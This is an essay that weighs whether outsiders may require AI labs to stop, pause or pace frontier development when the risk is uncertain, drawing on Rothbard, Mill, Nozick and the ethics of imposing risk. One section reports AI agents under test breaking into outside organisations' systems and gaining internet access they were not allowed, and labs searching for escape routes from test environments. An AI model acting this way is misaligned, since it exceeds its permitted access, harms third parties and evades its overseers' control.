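# Whether AI labs may be told to stop or slow frontier development when the risk is uncertain

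## What AI labs are being asked to do, and the argument in outline

Frontier development is the training and testing of AI systems more capable than any that exist. It doesn't include selling or using current ones. A few companies, usually called labs, lead this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they fund it with their own revenue and their investors' money. Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Some scientists and some of these companies' executives believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe, but no one has shown whether they will. The dispute is over whether people outside a lab may tell it to stop or slow down while the risk remains uncertain.

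A lab that objects says that the money is its own and the danger is unproven. Outsiders reply that their lives are at stake, which answers only the point about ownership. If a system got out of control, it would harm people who own no shares in the lab, never used its products and were never asked, so paying for the work does not obviously settle who may decide about it. But the reply assumes that lives are at stake, which the lab says no one has proven. Much of the moral argument is an attempt to answer that objection.

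### Stopping, pausing and pacing

People who want restraint ask AI labs to stop, pause or pace frontier development. Stopping means ending it with no set date for resuming. Pausing means halting it for a limited time or until a condition is met. Pacing means continuing more slowly so that safety work keeps up. A lab that trains nothing new until an outside inspector gives approval is pausing, while a lab that spreads the same training over twice as many months is pacing.

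The best-known early demand came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but the labs kept training. Today's systems are far more powerful than GPT-4, so the letter is now mainly of historical interest.

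In October 2025 the same institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, released a statement with a narrower target: superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart humans. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch, according to *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), an AFP report in SpaceDaily. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, seven other Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public firmly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reprints these conditions in its newsletter. The ban is strictly a pause, since it could end, but it comes close to a stop because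 it has no end date and its conditions are demanding. It applies only to superintelligence, so a lab could in principle honour it and still train a somewhat better model next month.

In June 2026 one of the labs made a request too. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic wanted a mechanism for all developers to slow down or halt temporarily, and to check on one another, if recursive self-improvement outran society's ability to manage the risks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Anthropic was not proposing an immediate pause. In July employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the phrase soon became the name for the most moderate of the demands.

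### The incidents of 2026 and Amodei's two essays

Concern rose sharply that summer because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had accessed outside computer systems without permission while their developers were testing them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. OpenAI announced in July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion by its Muse model in August, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during an earlier test. The AI evaluator Transluce described attempts against a Canadian government website that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently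 attribute them to OpenAI. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

These cases are good evidence that systems under test can act on strangers without permission, and that the problem is not limited to one careless company. They are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes this about the Hugging Face break-in, which he says hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He worries about the same behaviour in a more capable system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) guessed that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast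 holds only if the agents' abilities grow faster than their developers' control over them.

His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has provided some independent support for this. It examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI, METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The estimate covers one company and one type of task.

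In September, Amodei asked for pacing, which, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted each lab to first give outside evaluators employee-like access. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, followed by an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

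Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, added an outline of possible legislation and rejected stronger demands more explicitly. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

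Those reasons do not all count against the same proposal. Fear of authoritarian states is a reason against a pause by one lab or one country, but a much weaker one against a pause that binds everyone and that everyone can verify. The arguments that AI will bring benefits and that it can be built safely apply to both kinds of pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and wants more restraint than Amodei does, asks Amodei to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. He also finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of why Anthropic would notice in time if it could not. Both points are fair. Showing that a pause is infeasible helps answer whether it could be enforced, but does not settle whether a lab would wrong anyone by carrying on.

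On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, moved some way towards conditional limits. Their *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the limits could move as safeguards improve. According to News' summary of the plan, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. This pacing could become a pause, because a lab whose safeguards fell short at a threshold would have to wait there.

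### What the labs had done by December 2026

By then, OpenAI had paused development work several times. In early August 2026 it paused some work on Astra, then unreleased, because its own tests could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back model development over security. On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which attributed it to the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. For two weeks OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and feedback, on the models it meant to release next. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as Help Net Security's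 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

The September pause went further and was shorter. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model gained internet access it should not have had. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In between, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, separately reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not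 verified the fixes. At the end of September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which limits release rather than development.

Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But if Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as last year, as METR estimates, a six-week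 delay still leaves it well ahead of last year's schedule.

The other step concerns recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends, though he says it may rise. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, although CNN's story in Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced lines.

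In the terms used here, OpenAI has briefly paused parts of its frontier development and Anthropic has been pacing. Each lab chose its own measures and can reverse them. These measures are useful evidence that a lab can survive slowing down for some weeks, but they don't address whether anyone else may require it to slow down. In their post, Altman and Brockman cite the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards.

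Governments have so far asked AI labs for few binding commitments. In September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies are to police themselves. MercoPress reported the accord as voluntary in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (September 2026). The states have led on regulation, and politicians in Washington are arguing over whether a federal law should override state laws. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and calls for new restrictions are growing.

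The White House has agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). Beijing is therefore willing to talk about AI risk, but it has not promised to slow its own labs. The channel lets each government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but does not limit what the labs in either country may train.

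### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the outsider's case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier development exposes people outside the lab to a chance of grave harm.
2. Exposing people to such a chance needs a justification that they could accept.
3. Lack of proof that the harm will come does not remove that need.
4. Slowing down would reduce the danger at a tolerable cost.
5. Outsiders may therefore demand that labs slow down.

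A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. The argument begins with the claim that frontier development is a risk imposition, and a grave one. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to very many people, and an existential risk is a chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. The exposure can begin before a lab sells anything. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Opponents reply that a few break-ins are far from a catastrophe, and that the chance of anything worse may be close to zero.

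Justifying a risk to people in terms they could accept is less demanding than getting their consent. Drivers do not ask every pedestrian for permission, but they can point to traffic rules that protect pedestrians and to a road system that benefits pedestrians as well. Opponents object that owners may use their property as they like until they actually harm someone, or that ordinary life would become unworkable if people had to justify every small risk to everyone it affected.

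The claim about proof relies on the most theory. A common way to weigh a risk is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By that measure, a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths, and otherwise none, counts the same as 10 certain deaths. The calculation needs probabilities, and AI may be a case of deep uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known but have no well-supported probabilities. Some people then use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which needs no probabilities. Others rely on a precautionary principle, any rule that allows or requires protective action against a serious threat before it is proven.

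The dispute behind these rules is over who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence and loses if it is missing. The lab's complaint puts the burden on outsiders, while the superintelligence statement of 2025 puts it on developers. A developer with this burden would have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard objection is that anyone can allege an unproven danger, so a rule that lets suspicion halt work would halt nearly all of it.

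Whether the benefits of slowing outweigh the harms depends on what labs are asked to do. Two rich companies could evidently bear delays of eleven days and six weeks, but we can infer little from that about the harm of a pause lasting years. The benefit of slowing is option value, the value of delaying an irreversible choice while one can still learn something that would change it. Amodei, for one, thinks studying current models is now useful for this. Opponents answer that delay withholds cures and other goods from people who need them, and that rivals would use the time to catch up. Someone could therefore accept that the benefits outweigh the harms for pacing but not for a stop.

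The conclusion also requires that the critic have standing, which the premises do not establish. Philosophers use this term for a person's entitlement to criticise another or demand something of them, whether or not the criticism is correct. A lab may be acting wrongly even if a particular critic has no standing to demand that it change course. Opponents say that if anyone may give a lab orders, it is a legislature, and certainly not a crowd of signatories or a competitor who stands to gain from the limits it proposes.

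## Whether owning the money and computers gives a lab the right to decide alone

The claim that a lab may decide alone starts from a theory of property in which people own their bodies and their labour, may acquire unowned things by working on them, and may trade or give away what they have acquired. A lab gets its computers through such trades. Investors give it money in return for shares, and it spends the money on chips. If every trade was voluntary and nobody stole anything, then on this theory outsiders have no say over what the lab does with its chips.

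### The case for leaving owners alone

*Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (Rothbard, 1982) gives the strictest version of the argument. Rothbard, a libertarian economist, held that the law should forbid only the physical invasion of other people's bodies or justly held property. He thought harm was too vague a test. If one firm sells a better razor blade, its rival's business loses value, but the firm hasn't invaded the rival's property and owes it nothing. By the same reasoning, a lab whose systems make a profession obsolete has wronged nobody, however much the people in it lose.

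Rothbard applied the same test to danger. He argued that a person may use force in self-defence only after someone else has begun an overt act of aggression. Pointing a gun qualifies, but frowning from across the street doesn't, even if it terrifies somebody. He quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who wrote that the act "must be more than 'risky'". Rothbard thought the courts should do nothing when the facts are unclear, because forcing an innocent person to stop would itself be aggression. He answered the worry that this leaves everyone exposed by arguing that the law can only move risk from one person to another. For example, letting nervous people shoot first would endanger anyone who frowned.

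Defenders of experiment also argue that nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed. Many inventions that people now rely on once looked foolish to most observers, but their owners could try them anyway because they needed nobody's agreement. If every worried person had a veto, almost nothing new would begin. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the alternative "permissionless innovation", under which people may experiment by default and society deals with problems as they appear. He makes an exception where critics have a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, so even his position leaves room to argue that AI is such a case.

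The appeal to past progress is a good reply to people who think a project is foolish, but a poor one to people who fear it. Outsiders who thought a project foolish usually expected its owners to lose their own money, which the owners had every right to risk. People who fear an AI catastrophe expect to lose their own lives. Past successes are also weak evidence about a failure that nobody would survive to record. The objection to vetoes is sound, but it applies only to letting each worried person block a project. A law that a legislature passes after hearing both sides gives no individual that power.

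Rothbard's principle also gives the lab limited protection, because it restricts only the use of force, including the force of law. He lists lying, treachery and ingratitude as wrongs that the law should leave alone, but accepts that people may respond by refusing to deal with the offender. So even if he is right and ownership protects a lab from being forced to stop, outsiders may still tell it to stop, and may refuse to work for it or buy from it.

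### What Mill meant by a definite risk

John Stuart Mill valued experiment as highly as any libertarian, but in *Of Individuality, as one of the Elements of Well-being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people should be free to act on their opinions only "at their own risk and peril". He calls this proviso indispensable. Someone who tests a new drug on himself meets it, but a lab whose systems can harm strangers doesn't.

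In the next chapter, *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, Mill argues that society has jurisdiction over conduct that damages other people's interests. He means that society may discuss whether interfering would promote the general welfare, and may still decide to leave the person alone. He extends this principle to danger, saying that "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public makes the case a matter of morality or law rather than liberty.

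Mill contrasts "definite" damage with what he calls contingent or constructive injury, the harm someone does to society without breaking any specific duty or hurting any particular person. He says society shouldn't punish a private citizen merely for being drunk, but should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. The policeman may not have hurt anyone yet, and Mill doesn't ask how likely he is to do so. But people depend on him, and anyone can see how his condition could injure them. On this reading, "definite" rules out vague complaints that someone's way of life corrupts society, but a danger can be definite even if nobody has measured it.

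A defender of the labs could read Mill more strictly and say that a risk is definite only when experience has shown roughly how often the harm follows. After the break-ins of 2026, further intrusions are a definite risk even on this reading. The risk of a catastrophe is not, and it becomes less definite the more steps the argument from intrusions to catastrophe needs. The intrusions are enough to give society jurisdiction over frontier development, but how far society may go to prevent a catastrophe is still an open question.

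### Nozick on banning risks and paying for them

Nozick, who defends strong property rights, describes ownership in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as the right to choose among the permissible uses of a thing. In his example, my rights in my knife let me leave it wherever I like, "but not in your chest". Other people's rights determine which uses are permissible, so a lab's ownership of its computers can't by itself show that the lab may use them to put strangers at risk.

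In his fourth chapter, Nozick imagines a boundary around each person, set by that person's rights, and asks what should happen when someone crosses it without consent. One policy would let people cross any boundary as long as they compensate the victim afterwards. He defines full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. If every victim is fully compensated, it isn't obvious why society should prohibit anything.

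He objects that some offenders will escape detection and never pay, and that bare compensation divides the benefits of a trade unfairly. Suppose you would pay up to $1,000 to use my land and I would accept anything above $200. If we bargained, we would settle somewhere in between. If you could instead use the land without my consent and pay me $200 afterwards, you would keep the whole gain.

Nozick's most original objection concerns fear. A man who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger told the man, "I might break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he would spend the month afraid. Many people who were never attacked would live with the same fear and receive nothing. Their fear would come from the system that permits such attacks, so no particular attacker would owe them compensation. Nozick concludes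 that society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated. Fear alone isn't enough to justify a prohibition, because the act must also cross someone's boundary.

This argument fits AI imperfectly. The thousands of signatures on the superintelligence statement show that many people are afraid, but plenty of others aren't. Nozick also concedes that people who grew up with a danger might learn to tolerate it, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for a ban. His point that some injuries, most clearly death, can't be compensated matters more here. Allowing someone to cause such an injury only if they compensate the victim afterwards amounts to forbidding it, because nobody can meet the condition.

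But he doesn't conclude that society should ban every risky act. If society punished people for every accidental harm, nobody could feel secure, however good their intentions. Often nobody knows who the victim will be, so the person acting can't ask for consent. And some risky activities, such as mining and running trains, are too valuable to give up.

Nozick therefore considers a threshold, where an act might violate someone's rights if its expected harm to that person reaches some fixed amount. But people in the natural-rights tradition believe that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold could be no higher than a penny. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected harm of one cent, so driving past a pedestrian could violate the pedestrian's rights. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way of drawing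 the line, and he says that nobody has produced a satisfactory alternative.

That difficulty is real for small risks, but a 1 per cent chance of death is not small. At the same value of life, its expected cost is $100,000 for every person exposed, far above any threshold that would leave ordinary life possible. Uncertainty about the exact threshold therefore helps a lab little unless the chance of catastrophe is very much lower than 1 per cent.

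Nozick considers three policies for any particular risky act: prohibiting it, permitting it if the person pays whoever is actually harmed, or permitting it if the person pays everyone exposed. The last seems fairest to him, but calculating and delivering all the payments would be enormously expensive. He discusses a cheaper scheme from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom. Driving works roughly like this, although, as Nozick notes, a child who dies on the road never had that freedom. Frontier development fits the scheme much less well, because a few companies impose the risk and almost none of the people exposed can impose anything similar in return.

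Using AI products doesn't clearly mean that the public has accepted the risk of frontier development. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), published in the same issue of the libertarian Cato Institute's journal as Rothbard's article, discusses the difference between accepting a risk and having it imposed, with examples that include nuclear reactors and laboratories that keep virulent organisms. A person who buys electricity from a reactor hasn't obviously agreed to a meltdown. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe accepts that the recipe may be bad, but it would be strange to infer consent to whatever the next model might do. People who never use AI haven't accepted even the risks of using it.

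When society prohibits a risky act, it may owe something to the person it stops. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. A ban on his driving makes other people safer but leaves him badly off in a society that depends on cars. Under what Nozick calls the principle of compensation, the people who gain the safety should make up for his disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. The principle covers disadvantages compared with the normal situation, not every loss of profit. Neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer who is barred from using a dangerous process but has other profitable ways to work, or to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

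A lab under a pause looks more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. It loses its most profitable option but can still sell its current models. It could reply that investors paid for better models and that old ones won't support the company for long. This reply gets stronger the longer the halt lasts. Even so, Nozick would not let the lab charge the public whatever safety is worth to them, because merely refraining from endangering others is no more a productive service than a blackmailer's silence. In practice, whether governments should compensate labs also depends on the form of restraint they choose.

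Nozick admits that he is "not completely comfortable" with a principle whose details he hasn't worked out. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution for risky acts radically mistaken. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step. These criticisms give a lab only limited help. If no state has legitimate authority, a government has none over a lab, but individuals would still have the right of self-defence from which Nozick derives the power to stop dangerous activities.

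### Why strict property rights restrain the lab too

In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) finds fault with the whole approach of theories that follow John Locke in treating property as a natural right. They are too strict about pollution. Smoke that drifts onto a neighbour's land enters it without consent, so a person who takes property rights literally must object to it, however useful the factory. The theories may also be too lax about risks that never lead to actual damage, because such risks do not physically affect anyone's property. Railton thinks this should trouble anyone who values property rights as an expression of respect for persons. He considers ways of modifying the theories and concludes that these changes generally create more problems than they solve.

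Both faults appear if we apply the theory to a lab. Suppose the generators at a lab's data centre send exhaust over the gardens next door. Read literally, the theory means any neighbour could demand that the lab switch them off, even if the fumes were slight or the research important. Yet the lab might be free to risk the same neighbours' lives as long as no harm resulted. If the lab's defenders relax the rule about fumes because the work is useful, they admit that usefulness can outweigh a property right, and they can't then refuse to count danger against the work. The lab's appeal to ownership fails either way, since the strict rule would stop much of its business and the relaxed rule requires someone to weigh its benefits against its risks.

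In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, Lercher (2007) proposes a position between banning all risk and allowing all of it. People would have a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally, and would otherwise be free to act. They could drive carefully, for example, but not drunk. A lab's right to proceed would then depend on how carefully it worked, and it could hardly be the only judge of that, any more than a drunk driver could. The proposal assumes that a risk can wrong someone before any harm follows, which needs a separate argument.

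### Acting now and paying later

Someone who rejects restraint in advance can still insist that a lab pay for any damage it causes. Rothbard, who takes this position, holds that someone who shoots at an attacker and hits a bystander owes the bystander compensation, even if he acted reasonably. Under this rule, a lab couldn't excuse itself by showing that it had followed its industry's best practice. Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, points out that much legal scholarship divides a tort, or civil wrong, into risk and harm. A rule of paying afterward charges only for the harm, and relies on the prospect of having to pay to make people careful. This works well enough for most activities. For example, a haulage firm that expects to pay for its crashes has a reason to maintain its brakes.

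The rule depends on the firm's ability to pay. About 8.2 billion people are alive. At $10 million each, roughly the value US regulators use to assess safety rules, their lives are worth $82 quadrillion, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of $820 trillion. The $81 billion from Anthropic's share sale is about one ten-thousandth of that. A company worth $1 trillion could cover about 1/820 of it. Such a company could cover the full expected loss only if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 82,000 or lower.

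These figures are crude. Regulators infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks, which is a poor guide to the cost of everyone dying, and the calculation ignores future generations. But even if we divide both the value of a life and the probability by ten, the expected loss is still $8.2 trillion.

The lab may reply that the benefits could be just as vast. But Nozick's proposal for pollution requires compensation as well as a net benefit. Airport noise, for example, lowers the value of nearby homes. He would let the noisier flights continue only if their benefits to passengers exceed that cost, and he wants those who benefit to compensate the homeowners, for instance by paying for soundproofing. By the same reasoning, a lab that relied on the size of its benefits would also have to explain how the people who gained would compensate those who bore the danger.

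Lawyers call an injurer who can't pay for the harm "judgment-proof", and being judgment-proof distorts decisions long before any accident. Suppose the trillion-dollar company can train a system with a 99 per cent chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Shareholders can't usually lose more than their shares, so their expected financial loss is $10 billion against an expected gain of $99 billion, and the project looks excellent to them. The expected loss to everyone else is thousands of times greater than the gain. Shareholders and executives would die too, which gives them a reason for caution that isn't counted in these figures. But people routinely risk their own lives for money or glory, and here they would also be imposing the same risk on 8 billion others.

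Insurance normally compensates victims when the injurer can't. Insurers collect premiums from many clients, few of whom have accidents in the same year, and use the money to pay the claims of those who do. A global catastrophe would produce all its claims at once and overwhelm the insurers' reserves. Insurers also have no record of similar losses from which to calculate a premium. After extinction, there would be no claimant, court or insurer. Nozick suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to it while they are alive, to a buyer who would collect from the injurer later. Nobody would buy that right for human extinction, because no buyer would survive to collect.

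Reformers of liability law propose making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 for punitive damages when an AI system does minor harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous. Amodei says that the Hugging Face break-in did minimal economic damage, so ordinary compensation for it would be small. Under a rule like Weil's, a court could add a sum for the greater harm that the developer had risked. If there are about 1,000 near misses for every disaster, the developer should pay a thousandth of the disaster's cost for each near miss. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion at the value of life used above, so the charge would be $1 billion per near miss. A large lab could pay that, though it would certainly notice the loss. For extinction the charge would be $82 trillion, which no lab could pay.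 The method also works only if near misses come before the disaster, so it could not charge a developer whose system killed everyone in its first serious failure.

Compulsory insurance would require a lab to buy cover before training began. An insurer with its own money at stake would inspect the safeguards, charge more for weak ones and refuse the worst cases. Even a policy limited to smaller disasters would make the lab pay for part of the risk before any harm occurred. Nozick objects that a ban on acting without cover punishes people who may never hurt anyone, because they lack money. This objection is serious for a driver who can't afford insurance, but much less so for a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars.

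These reforms would help with disasters that leave the courts working and the developer solvent. But a lab that accepts them gives up its claim to decide alone. Under compulsory insurance, a legislature sets the terms and an insurer can halt the work by refusing coverage, and neither has to wait for proof that harm will follow.

### Whether the resources are wholly the lab's own

Some critics dispute that the resources belong to the lab. Labs have trained their models on text and images made by millions of people, few of whom they asked or paid. Their methods came partly from taxpayer-funded research, and their data centres use electricity grids that other customers help pay for.

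Even libertarians can take the complaint about data seriously, because they protect only property that is justly held. Rothbard observes that a man who takes his own stolen watch back from the thief commits no theft, and Nozick includes a principle for rectifying past injustice. If a lab copied books unlawfully, it owes their authors something, and perhaps it should stop using the copies. But the remedy belongs only to the people whose work the lab took, so a neighbour who has never published anything gains no claim. Even a novelist with a claim for damages doesn't gain the right to halt a model trained on data that the lab has bought.

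Public research supports a weaker claim, since governments generally publish it for anyone to use. A bakery that relies on published chemistry and mains electricity doesn't have to let the public choose its recipes. If a data centre pushes up other customers' electricity bills, they have a separate grievance and can fairly ask the lab to cover the increase. Governments may also attach safety conditions when they offer a lab subsidies, cheap land or a new grid connection, as they could with any company seeking public help.

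All this may justify payments to authors, higher electricity charges or conditions on subsidies. It adds little to the case for stopping dangerous work, because a lab that had paid for every book and generated all its own power would expose strangers to the same risk.

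## When exposing other people to a risk is itself a wrong

### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. You are in the back with two members of your family. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes, but you work out that there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. If you expect to live another 40 years, a 1 per cent chance of death shortens your life by about five months on average, far more than the five minutes you would save.

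Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, then OpenAI's next model. He notes three differences. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that releasing an AI model ends in catastrophe. The stakes are larger on both sides, with far more good to gain and eight billion lives to lose. And the driver asks the passenger's permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström believes that each difference makes the case for restraint stronger than in the taxi, but only the lack of permission clearly does.

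An unknown probability may be higher or lower than 1 per cent. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, and anyone who agrees has more reason to refuse than the passenger does, while someone whose best guess is one in a million has less. Uncertainty is still a reason for care, as the philosopher Hansson (2004) illustrates with a revolver in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Even if you have opened the revolver, checked it carefully and concluded that it is empty, you can sensibly refuse to let someone point it at your head and pull the trigger, because you now need to be surer than you did when you were only tidying up. A lab's confidence in its safeguards may likewise be high enough for selling software but not for risking lives. This is a reason to check the safeguards again, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

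Larger stakes could strengthen or weaken the case for imposing a risk, depending on how the expected benefits compare with the expected harms. Suppose a new system would give everyone ten more healthy years, with a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. For a person with 40 years left, the expected loss is still about five months, but the expected gain is now nearly ten years. Nobody has shown that any model will do this. Häggström is probably right that the benefits of releasing a single product, such as GPT-5, were small compared with the harm he feared. Defenders of the labs have a better case when they point to everything that AI might eventually do, but then they have to explain why slower development wouldn't deliver the same benefits.

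A lab's position is worse than the driver's because the lab lacks permission. A driver who asks his passengers, and stops when they say no, has wronged nobody. If he jumped the bridge without asking, they would have a complaint against him even if he landed safely and they arrived early. The outsider's case against the labs depends on whether people exposed to a risk from AI without being asked have the same complaint.

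### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never hurts

Nozick's difficulty with drivers and pedestrians is half of a wider puzzle. If people have a right against every risk, however small, then even a neighbour who makes toast violates it, since a toaster can start a fire. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if people have no such right, then a man who spins the cylinder of a revolver and pulls the trigger at a sleeping stranger's head does nothing wrong if the chamber turns out to be empty and the stranger never finds out. Hardly anyone accepts either result, so there must be a moral difference between what the man does and making toast.

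Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposing people to unwanted risk harms them even if no injury follows, because they have a legitimate interest in avoiding it. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, disagrees. In his example, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe accepts that Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but denies that the risk harmed him. That seems right, since it's hard to name anything in Adam's life that went worse. The disagreement matters mainly to people who think society may restrict only harmful conduct. They must either accept Finkelstein's claim or make an exception for risk, as Mill did.

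According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks an explanation of why imposing risk is wrong must work even when no injury follows and the victim feels no distress. Nozick's argument from fear fails this test, because the sleeping stranger isn't afraid. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people takes away some of their safe options and so reduces their autonomy. Similarly, hidden traps along several of the paths people might take limit where they can safely walk, even if they never step in one. A risk of extinction would fit this account well, since nobody could choose a life that was safe from it.

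Philosophers also disagree about which facts decide whether it was wrong to impose a risk. In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Critics reply that if she was permitted to turn on the stove, she can't have had a duty not to cause what followed. If the actual facts decide the matter, including facts that come to light only later, nobody can say today whether a lab is wronging the public, because that depends on whether its systems will turn out to be dangerous.

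Oberdiek rejects that approach. He judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have after investigating with reasonable care, as another Jotwell review explains. By this standard, a lab that didn't look hard enough can't excuse itself by saying it found no danger, but a lab isn't to blame for a danger that no reasonable investigation would have revealed. Since 2026, any reasonable developer has known that models under test sometimes break into outside systems. Oberdiek's standard also fits a common view, described by Finkelstein, that two people who impose the same unjustified risk are equally blameworthy even if only one kills somebody, because they differ only in luck.

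### Thresholds and reciprocity

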